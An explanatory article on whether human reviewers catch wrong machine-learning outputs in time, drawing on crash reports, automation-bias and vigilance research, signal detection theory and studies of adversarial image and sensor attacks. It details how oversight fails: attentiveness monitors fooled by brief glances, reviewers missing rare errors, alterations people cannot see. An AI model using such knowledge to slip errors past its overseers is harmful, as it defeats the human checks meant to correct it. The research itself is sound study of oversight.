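# Human override of machine learning decisions: whether people notice abnormal outputs in time to stop them

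## What a human override is and what it has to do

A human override is a person's rejection, correction or interruption of an automated decision before or while it takes effect. Most of the decisions discussed here come from machine learning models, which are programs that derive their behaviour from large numbers of examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples of overrides include a driver taking the wheel back from a lane-keeping system, a radiologist disagreeing with a program's reading of a scan, and a software developer refusing a command that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) is about to run. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people in many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard but seldom specify what it should consist of. Oversight in their sense also includes slower work,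 such as retraining a model whose accuracy has drifted over some weeks, whereas an override applies to a single output and must be made within a limited time.

### A crash in Mountain View

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla sport utility vehicle was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. Autopilot controlled the speed and kept the car in its lane, while the driver was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. Near a left-hand exit, the system steered the car out of its lane and into the gore, the triangle of pavement between the exit and the main road, where no car should be. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the crash from the car's logs. The steering began 5.9 seconds before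 impact. Two seconds later the car was fully inside the gore, no longer detected the vehicle it had been following, and began to speed up towards its set speed of 75 mph. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. The car gave no warning that it had left its lane, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

The driver could have seen the hazard coming. Investigators drove the same stretch four days later at about the same hour and found minor sun glare and some worn paint, but the lines around the gore were readily visible. A game was open on his phone, and the NTSB concluded that it had most likely distracted him.

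He had also dealt with the same fault before. On 27 February and 19 March, apparently at the same spot, Autopilot had steered left and he had steered back within two seconds, with his hands on the wheel. After the second incident he texted a friend that Autopilot had nearly taken him into the median "again". So he knew about the fault and had the skill to correct it, and the car had responded when he steered.

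### Five steps, multiplied

For an override to work, five things have to happen in order:

1. The abnormality is visible to the person, on the road, on the screen or in whatever else they have in front of them.
2. The person notices it.
3. The person judges that the output is wrong, and not merely surprising.
4. The person decides to object.
5. The person acts, and the action takes effect before the harm does.

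The driver completed all five steps on the two earlier trips. On 23 March he probably failed at the second and did not reach the remaining three.

The chance that the whole sequence succeeds is a product:

P(override) = P(visible) × P(noticed, if visible) × P(judged wrong, if noticed) × P(decides to object, if judged wrong) × P(acts in time, if decided)

If, for illustration, each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole override succeeds 0.9⁵ of the time, or 59%. The steps don't have to be independent for this calculation, because each probability already assumes that the earlier steps went well. For the override to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. The override also can't succeed more often than its least reliable step. Better brakes, for example, don't help a driver who misses a hazard while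 looking at a phone.

Splitting the task up like this has precedents. In computer security, Cranor proposed a framework in 2008 for working out where a person fails at a security task, and advised removing the person from the task where possible and supporting them where not. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts a list from earlier work of four things that an effective overseer must have: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access (being in a position to know what is going on) bears on the first three steps, and causal power on the last. Self-control and fitting intentions bear on the fourth, since a person can be fairly sure that an output is wrong and still let it through, because the queue is long or because they would have to explain themselves only if they disagreed with the machine.

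### Approving and watching

Human override has two common forms. With a *human in the loop*, nothing happens until someone approves it. For example, an AI agent shows a permission prompt and waits, or a program marks a suspected bleed on a head scan and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person, such as the driver using Autopilot, watches and can step in.

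If the person does nothing, a system that needs their approval stops, while one they only watch keeps running. Requiring approval is therefore much safer for the fifth step, since withholding it doesn't require a quick reaction. It does little for the second and third steps, because a person can approve out of habit without noticing anything.

It is also hard to tell whether the person supervising a system is paying attention. In February 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at about 75 mph on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the stationary car's driver. The Ford had a camera that monitored whether its own driver was watching the road. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), he looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds of the last five, and for most of the rest he looked at the console, where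 the navigation display would have been. The monitoring system still classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It registered distraction only if a driver looked away continuously for more than five seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count.

### Strange inputs and wrong outputs

People often confuse abnormal inputs with abnormal outputs. An *abnormal input* is unlike those the model was built for, whether by accident or because someone altered it. If someone altered it to make the model get it wrong, it is an *adversarial input*. An *abnormal output* is wrong or unusual for the model, and would do harm if acted on. Either can occur without the other. A model may correctly read a road sign half covered in snow. At Mountain View, the software produced a wrong output from an ordinary scene, a dry highway on a clear morning with some faded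 paint. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost its prediction of the lane or had picked up a stronger line on the far side of the gore, but the NTSB could not establish the exact reason.

The distinction matters because the person's job is to stop bad outputs. Someone who watched only for strange inputs would have found little to object to on Highway 101, and elsewhere would reject many correct answers to odd questions. The harder case is the *silent failure*, an error that the system does not announce and no alarm reveals. Autopilot had an alarm for hands off the wheel, and it had gone off earlier on the same trip. But at that speed and behind another car, the first alert came only after three minutes with no hands detected, and the fatal error took six seconds.

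Crossing what the system did with what the person did gives four outcomes.

| | The person objects | The person lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is wrong** | Wrong output stopped | Wrong output passed |
| **The output is right** | Right output rejected | Right output passed |

The top row gives the *hit rate*, the share of wrong outputs that the person stops. The bottom row gives the *false-alarm rate*, the share of right outputs that the person wrongly rejects. Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer, because one who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate and one who approves everything never raises a false alarm. The rates depend on how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones (their sensitivity) and how much evidence they want before objecting (their criterion). The number of cases in each cell also depends on how common wrong outputs are (their prevalence).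 Gaube and colleagues include the bottom row in their most demanding standard for oversight, synergy, in which the person intervenes on the errors and leaves the good outputs alone, and the person and the model together do better than either would alone.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry that people will do this badly is older than machine learning. Its best-known statement is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which examines what is left for the operator once engineers have automated everything they can. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft. She based her argument on other people's studies and ran no experiment herself.

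The designer thinks of the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes handling abnormal conditions. The operator must now monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. An experienced operator who only watches for long enough starts to perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant also becomes harder to recall, since people retrieve best what they use often. An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge points out that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift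 to get a feel for the process, whereas an operator who takes over in an emergency has to act on minimal information. Something is probably wrong with the process by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has less. She adds that the first generation of automated plants may have relied on operators who had learned by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills.

Monitoring is also hard, because people cannot pay effective attention for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. The designer can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Worse, good automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She writes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," because the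 computer was installed to make decisions faster and on more variables than a person can. The person therefore cannot check those decisions as they are made, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge was thinking of computers that followed fully specified rules. A learned model usually has no such rules to check a decision against, even when there is plenty of time, which makes this last point stronger. Her point about the tasks left over for people also holds up. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in the Ford that crashed in San Antonio would not slow for a stationary vehicle. Ford chose this because the sensors too easily mistake a distant sign or overpass for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily is dangerous too. The choice is defensible, but it left the driver to handle a rare event at high speed.

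Her remedies are less often repeated. She argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, and that operators should spend some time at the controls in each shift or practise on a simulator. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued that nobody should build the plant.

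### Automation bias

Bainbridge's operator misses things through boredom and lack of practice. In the 1990s a group of psychologists working with NASA, including Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, described a more specific problem called *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. *Automation Bias*, their study of airline-style cockpits first published in 1998, describes pilots using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, the person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. In a *commission error*, the person follows the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it.

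*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a study that gives a sense of the size of the effect. Eighty students flew simulated flights while tracking a target with a joystick, watching gauges, and pressing a button as they passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed a response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to alert them to six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

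On the six events where the aid stayed silent, students who had it missed an average of 2.44, or about 41%. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, so they responded correctly only about 35% of the time, even though the right answer was on the screen. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

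The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and no lives were at stake. The comparison is still clean, because both groups faced the same events on the same instruments. People who cite automation bias tend to leave out that the students with the aid did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, even though the aid made them worse at catching its failures.

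### What people might add

Part of the case for keeping a person there anyway is that the person may know things the model doesn't. A driver may know that the road crew moved the cones this morning, and a doctor has talked to the patient, while the model has only the scan. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which covers the criticisms thoroughly, including Bainbridge's irony, also cites documented cases in which human operators identified a system's errors. The Mountain View driver did so twice. In San Antonio, the car ahead of the Ford changed lanes in time to avoid the same stationary vehicle.

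The other part of the case is that people's mistakes may differ from the model's, so even a less accurate person may be able to help. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a reviewer working alone would get 100 wrong. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, she will be right on about 45 of the model's 50 errors, but she may be right on none of them if she and the model find the same cases hard. Even when her mistakes are unrelated, she will also be wrong on about 95 of the decisions the model got right. If her decision always replaced the model's, there would be 100 errors, twice as many as the model makes alone. She reduces the number of errors only if she objects selectively, where she has good reason to think she knows better.

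Automation bias matters here because it makes people more likely to repeat the machine's mistakes. In Skitka's study, students without an aid caught nearly all of the six events the aid failed to flag, while students with the aid missed many of them. The effect presumably varies with the job and with how much time the person has. Bainbridge grants that people can be "impressive problem solvers" when they are not under time pressure. A radiologist can sometimes put a scan aside and come back to it, but a driver at 70 mph has to decide immediately.

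## Why rare errors are hard to catch

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can struggle to catch rare errors, because nearly everything she checks is right. Part of the difficulty is arithmetic and would affect someone who never got tired or bored. The rest comes from how people respond to rare events and long periods of monitoring. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer tells a signal from noise, helps separate the two.

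### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose that each output strikes the reviewer as more or less wrong, and that a single number captures how wrong it looks to her. Wrong outputs tend to score higher than right ones, but the two groups overlap, so she will make some mistakes wherever she draws the line. In the simplest version of the theory, the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. Her sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is the position of the line above which she objects, measured from the point halfway between the peaks. Anyone who knows her hit rate H and her false-alarm rate F can work out both:

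d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A reviewer who stops 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9, and a c of about 0.7. A reviewer who could not tell wrong outputs from right ones would have a d′ of 0. A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards letting outputs through, and a negative c means that she leans towards stopping them.

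A reviewer's hit rate, the share of errors she catches, can fall because she has become more reluctant to object or because she has become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones. The hit rate alone is not enough to distinguish these causes, but her false alarms can help. They fall along with her hits if she has become more reluctant, and hold steady or rise if she has become worse at telling outputs apart. A clearer display may restore that ability, but it does less for a reviewer who notices an odd output and decides it is probably nothing.

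### How much evidence to ask for

Some reluctance is rational. The ideal observer in the theory weighs each impression by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that impression is when the output is wrong than when it is right. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the ideal observer objects only when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of rejecting a right output / cost of passing a wrong one]

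where p is the prevalence of wrong outputs. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 1 when half the outputs are wrong and 99 when 1% are. The reason is that right outputs are so numerous. With 99 of them for every wrong one, an impression that is 50 times likelier to come from a wrong output still comes from a right one about two times in three.

In the bell-curve model, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of this threshold divided by d′. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.9, and equal costs, that gives:

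| Prevalence of wrong outputs | Likelihood ratio needed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 83% | 17% |
| 10% | 9 | 42% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 7% | 0.04% |

The reviewer's ability is the same in every row. At 1% prevalence her best policy stops only 7% of errors, so a reviewer who passes most rare errors need not be lazy or incompetent. This policy assumes that passing a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one, which is seldom true. If passing a wrong output were 99 times as bad, the threshold at 1% prevalence would drop back to 1 and she should stop 83% of the errors. But her employer would have to accept that she would also reject 17% of the right outputs.

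### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. At the rates given earlier, the reviewer stops 60% of wrong outputs (H = 0.60) and rejects 5% of correct ones (F = 0.05). She therefore stops 60 of the 100 wrong outputs and passes the other 40. She also rejects 495 of the 9,900 correct outputs, so only 60 of her 555 objections, about 11%, are right.

If each mistaken rejection is itself an error, the number of errors rises from 100 to 535. A reviewer who is right about 95% of the good outputs sounds careful, yet she has made the results more than five times worse. Review breaks even when mistaken rejections equal the errors stopped:

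(1 − p)F = pH, and therefore F = pH / (1 − p)

Here that false alarm rate is 0.006/0.99, or about 0.6%. To reduce her false alarms to that rate while still stopping 60% of the errors, she would need a d′ of about 2.8.

If a wrong output that gets through does k times as much harm as a rejected right one, the break-even false-alarm rate is k times as high. At her 5% rate, her checking prevents more harm than it causes once k exceeds 8.25, which is 495 divided by 60. A missed cancer is probably more than 8.25 times as harmful as an unnecessary second scan. It is much less obvious that wrongly granting a loan is that much worse than wrongly refusing one. The count of 535 also assumes that her rejection is final, but in many workplaces it only triggers another look, which takes time but does not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

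### Mackworth's clock

All this assumes that a reviewer's hit rate stays constant. Research on how it changes over time began in the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers hunting submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more signals as their watches went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter, the observers were extensively trained and clearly motivated, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why they were missing signals.

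Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second, and report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one step in a hundred. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. It recovered fully after the break. A telephone call halfway through a two-hour session, urging the participant to try harder, sharply improved performance. Warning people in advance to expect a dangerous period with more skips made no difference.

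Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*, and later experiments found it repeatedly. In many of them, performance stopped declining within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss came in the first 15. Bainbridge based her pessimism about monitoring on evidence of this kind.

### What declines, and why

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether people become less willing to report a signal during a watch or less able to detect one. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to two 1963 papers. Broadbent and Gregory attributed the change to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a clock hand that occasionally paused, found that sensitivity (d′) fell.

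In 1979 Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. He played people sounds at 15 or 30 a minute for 45 minutes. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than the normal one they remembered. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, as they would if the listeners had become more reluctant to respond. Their ability to tell targets from other sounds (sensitivity) fell only when the sounds came fast and they had to rely on memory. Someone who clicks quickly through a model's outputs and can compare them only with a sense of what normal looks like is arguably in much the same position.

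A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues then suggested that lost sensitivity was far more common. Across 138 conditions from 42 studies, sensitivity fell over a session by an average of 0.71 on a standardised scale, and the fall appeared in many kinds of task. But *Beyond detection rate* (2025) describes a problem with how most experiments measure this loss. Watchers in these tasks raise hardly any false alarms to begin with. When they become more cautious, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely fall any further, so the formula for d′, the measure of sensitivity, shows a loss that may not have happened.

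Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included some animals without four legs, which drew false alarms. When the researchers counted every response, sensitivity seemed to fall. When they counted only responses to animal words, they found that people had grown more cautious but were no less able to tell the four-legged animals from the others.

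People monitoring a system also sometimes look away or daydream. Someone who does this for a minute produces no hits and no false alarms, so their average results look like a mixture of caution and lost sensitivity. When researchers reanalysed one large dataset with a method that allowed for such lapses, they found evidence for lapses rather than a fall in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some tasks may still cause real losses of sensitivity, though many of the measured losses may be artefacts.

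The causes of the vigilance decrement are even less settled. Proposals include exhaustion of a mental resource, mind wandering, and deliberate resting. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) reviews work that attributes much of the decline to motivation and effort. Another explanation, supported by an analysis of 30 published studies, is that people start out expecting too many signals and respond less as they learn how rare the signals are. If so, part of the decrement is what an ideal observer would show while learning the signal rate p. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single cause explains everything, which seems reasonable given that a rest, a phone call and caffeine can all reduce the effect.

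### Rare targets in plain view

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they have time to look. A skip of Mackworth's pointer was over in a second, but a suitcase stays on an X-ray screen until the screener moves on. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that in a search task resembling baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did. Researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists other tasks in which researchers have since found it, including spotting road hazards and examining mammograms and skin lesions.

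People miss more targets when targets are rare mostly because their criterion shifts, making them less willing to report one. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), 141 people found 58% of targets when half the displays contained one and 40% when a tenth did. Their false alarm rate also fell, from 2% to 0.4%. Sensitivity (d′) calculated from these rates is almost the same in both conditions, at 2.3 and 2.4, while the criterion (c) rises from 0.9 to 1.5.

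Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence shifted the criterion by 1.80 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", a very large effect, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. They found no sign that professionals were less prone to this shift than novices. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies reported bigger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

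The shift toward caution was larger among people who were told after every trial whether they had been right than among people who got no feedback, presumably because a long run of correct "nothing there" answers taught them how rare the targets were. Many reviewers of machine decisions get feedback late or never, so laboratory results may overstate how cautious they become. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even become less cautious and start counting milder cases as targets.

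The criterion does not explain every miss. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) describes experiments in which people looked at fewer objects before giving up when targets were rare. They missed some targets because they never looked at them, and requiring less evidence to report a target would not have prevented those misses.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. They followed a quarter of the displays with a question about whether the person had been thinking about the task. People who were thinking about something else missed more targets. Once the researchers accounted for this, prevalence added little to most of their models. They do not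 claim that mind wandering explains everything, which seems wise because the study used one simple task and relied on people's own reports of what they were thinking about.

Rarity does not always make people miss more. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found that even novices were no more likely to miss a lesion when lesions were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

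### Cancers in the clinic and in the laboratory

The best evidence that the effect occurs in real work comes from breast screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) reports that about three or four women in every thousand screened have cancer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The added cancers served as seeded errors and raised prevalence only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one sitting of about three hours, knowing that it was a study.

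The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were visible. The false alarm rate was somewhat lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, although that difference could be chance. On these figures, readers in the clinic needed stronger evidence to report a cancer (a stricter criterion) and were also worse at telling cancers from normal cases (a d′ of about 1.4 against 1.8). The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, so rarity may not account for all of the gap. A fairer test is hard to design, though, because staff in a working clinic would notice if the cancer rate were raised to 50%.

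*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared the original screening decisions on 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital with those of three radiologists who read them again, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with an AI system. Half of the mammograms came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two using the formulas above.

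| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Study readers without AI, half the cases cancer | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Study readers with AI, half the cases cancer | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The study readers did not know the proportion of cancers, but they seem to have noticed that it was high and become much more willing to recall women. The drop in d′ between the first two rows probably happened because the study readers, unlike the original radiologists, did not have each woman's biopsy history or any symptoms she had reported.

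The AI's makers had not designed it for a list like this one, and the researchers used a threshold that matched radiologists in ordinary screening. Its advice made the readers more reluctant to recall women, closer to how they behave in ordinary screening. With it, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23, but they recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Their total errors, counting missed cancers and needless recalls equally, fell from 196 to 148. Among 10,000 women of whom 35 had cancer, the same rates would mean about 1,900 fewer healthy women recalled and about two more cancers missed. It is doubtful that the rates would carry over, since the study itself suggests that they change with prevalence.

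### Machines that seldom fail

Unlike the rare targets that screeners look for, a machine's failures become rarer as the machine improves. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people monitoring an automated system whose reliability either stayed constant or varied. People who also had other tasks were worse at catching failures when reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or varied. The researchers called the problem automation-induced complacency.

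This suggests that people missed failures more because their attention was elsewhere than because they had lost the ability to detect them, since people with nothing else to do spotted the failures well enough. It is also somewhat reasonable to spend less time checking a system that has worked steadily for half an hour, though this becomes a mistake once the system fails. Neither d′ nor c describes this very well, because someone who isn't looking at the gauge has no evidence to weigh, whatever their criterion. In the five-step account of an override, they fail at the noticing step.

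In a 1996 study by Molloy and Parasuraman, the automation failed only once. People who were also doing other tasks were more likely to catch the failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. In later experiments with simulated aircraft displays, realistically high reliability severely impaired monitoring, and people monitored less well as they gained experience with the system. People also become less likely to detect errors during long sessions of supervising AI agents.

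### When a better model still does less harm

Improving a model can make its remaining errors harder to catch, because the reviewer has less reason to object, less practice at objecting and less reason to pay attention. The improvement may still be worthwhile, since there are also fewer errors to catch.

The share of all decisions that are wrong and get past the reviewer is p(1 − H). Suppose that a new model lowers the prevalence of errors from p₁ to p₂, and that the reviewer's hit rate slips from H₁ to H₂. Fewer errors get through as long as

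(1 − H₂) / (1 − H₁) < p₁ / p₂

When errors become rarer, people miss fewer of them overall only if the miss rate rises by a smaller factor than the error rate falls. In Wolfe's figures, target prevalence fell fiftyfold, from 50% to 1%, while the miss rate rose only about fourfold, so missed targets fell from 3.5% of all images to 0.3%.

If the model improves enough, fewer errors get through no matter how many the reviewer misses. This happens when the new error rate, p₂, is below p₁(1 − H₁), the rate at which errors got past her before. In the 10,000-decision example, she missed 40 errors, so if the new model makes fewer than 40, fewer will get through even if she catches none. A fall in her hit rate can outweigh a smaller improvement. If the model's error rate goes from 1% to 0.8% and her hit rate drops from 60% to below 50%, more errors get through than before.

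Mistaken rejections belong in the sum as well. Measured in units of one mistaken rejection, the total harm per decision is

kp(1 − H) + (1 − p)F

where k is again how much worse it is to pass a wrong output than to reject a right one. Greater caution lowers F, which partly makes up for the extra misses. In the 10,000-decision example, with k at 1, nearly all the harm came from false alarms, so a reviewer who became more reluctant to object would improve the result.

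This test can still fail in ways the error rate does not show. The errors a better model still makes may be the convincing ones, in which case the reviewer's sensitivity falls along with her readiness to object. They may also be worse, which raises k. People also tend to use a better model for more decisions. If its owner halves the rate of uncaught errors but uses it for three times as many decisions, the total harm rises.

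Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, is more hopeful about people and AI checking the same work. If a researcher in a laboratory spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%, both will miss the same hazard only 6% of the time. The numbers are illustrative, and the 6% assumes that the two miss hazards independently. Radpour acknowledges that people who defer to the machine break this assumption, but expects errors to stay largely independent when the AI only advises. The complacency experiments give reason to doubt this, because how well people monitored the machine depended on how it had been behaving. The calculation also leaves out false warnings, which Radpour regards as friction. When real hazards are rare, false warnings can make up most of the warnings a reviewer sees.

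The reviewer contributes less as errors become rarer. If the system gets 1% of 10,000 decisions wrong and she catches 60% of the errors, she stops 60. If the error rate falls to 0.1% and she catches only 30%, she stops three. If mistaken rejections count as errors, more than three of them in those 10,000 decisions would make her review worse than no review. She could do more good if the system sent her only the doubtful cases, where errors are more common.

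## Whether people notice strange or manipulated inputs

Some errors are caused by abnormal inputs, whether accidental or adversarial, that a person could in principle notice in advance. A reviewer doesn't always have to notice them. If a program labels a photograph of a school bus "ostrich", she can reject the label without knowing what caused it. But often the output is harder to check, or it takes effect before she can stop it, and then a strange input may be her only warning. For example, a driver who sees something strange on the road ahead can take the wheel before the car swerves.

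### Invisible, ordinary or apparently harmless

People miss abnormal inputs for three different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

People sometimes can't see that an input has been manipulated, because the change may be too faint for the eye or may not exist in the scene at all. Researchers testing adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car a set distance behind the one in front, altered the camera's images before they reached the software, so a driver looking through the windscreen would have seen nothing unusual.

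Sometimes a person sees the alteration but mistakes it for something normal, such as a patch of sunlight on the road or a slight tint in a photograph.

In the least obvious case, a person sees that something is odd but does not know that it would mislead the machine. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, changed the shape of a traffic cone so that it looked slightly worn or broken. Driving software that combined a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, failed to detect it. In simulation, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. Anyone in that car could have seen the cone and might have noticed the damage, but most people would still expect the car to avoid it. To be alarmed, they would have to know what the software relies on to recognise a cone, which they could not learn by looking more closely.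 In the five-step account of an override, this is a failure at the judging step, after the person has already noticed the abnormality.

### Inspecting altered images

Designers of attacks on image-recognition models often describe their alterations as imperceptible but seldom test whether people notice them. To test this, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, recreated 20 published attacks on six collections of photographs, traffic signs and digits, and sent questionnaires to senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions. They received 1,526 responses, most covering 20 images or pairs. One set of questionnaires showed each image beside the untouched original and asked whether the two looked identical. A second set gave three clean images from the same collection as a guide, and a third gave nothing to compare with. The d′ and c columns below use the formulas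 for sensitivity and criterion from the previous section, with altered images in place of wrong outputs.

| What the inspector could compare with | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Three clean images from the same collection | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 | 0.1 |

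Liu and colleagues had expected the inspectors with nothing to compare with to do worst. They treat the rise from 62.2% to 67.9% as evidence against the common belief that attacks slip past people who don't know the material. The false alarms point the other way. They nearly doubled, and sensitivity fell. These inspectors caught more altered images because they flagged more images of every kind. (The d′ values are rough, since they pool very different attacks, and the side-by-side group answered a slightly different question.)

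Detection rates also varied widely between attacks. Inspectors flagged a conspicuous square patch about 99% of the time under all three conditions. They flagged a subtle warping of the image 28.5% of the time beside the original and 17.8% of the time with only sample images as a guide. When an attack used an ordinary photo filter, 98.6% of responses flagged it beside the original, but only 33% to 39% did without the original. The change was large and visible, but people often cannot tell that a photograph's tint is wrong unless they know what it was before. Reviewers at work seldom have the original, because only the altered version reaches the system.

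Clean inputs can look strange too. Inspectors with no reference flagged 48.8% of the clean images in a collection of digits pasted over coloured backgrounds, and three sample images reduced that to 30.3%. The figure stayed below 5.5% throughout for larger, more natural photographs. Showing people normal examples takes little effort and, on this evidence, prevents many false alarms, though it doesn't help them catch more alterations.

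These students also knew to look for alterations, and in the side-by-side test nine in ten pairs contained one. Real manipulation is presumably much rarer. Suppose that 10 images in 10,000 are altered and that an inspector with sample images performs at the rates in the table. She would catch about six of the ten and flag about 1,245 clean images. In practice she would probably become more reluctant to flag anything, as people do when targets are rare, and would catch fewer than six.

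Many attack designers measure how much the pixels have changed instead of asking people whether they notice. One standard measure, the mean squared difference between the original and altered images, tracked fairly well what inspectors noticed when they had the original (a rank correlation of 0.79 across attacks and image collections). The correlation fell to 0.55 when they had only sample images and to 0.42 when they had no reference. The measure is therefore weak evidence of whether a person without the original would notice the change.

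In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested how strongly an image must be altered before people notice. They showed 330 people recruited online 50 photographs of birds each, ten clean and 40 altered at one of four strengths. At the greatest strength, which changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, people recognised over 80% of the images as altered. They still recognised a majority at half that strength, but almost always missed the change at the lowest strength, a single step. The participants had seen examples of the strongest and weakest alterations beforehand, so they were about as well prepared as untrained people can be.

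A standard model correctly identified 73.7% of the clean bird photographs, but only 0.15% of those with the weakest alteration, a one-step change. An attacker would have no reason to use an alteration that people could see against that model.

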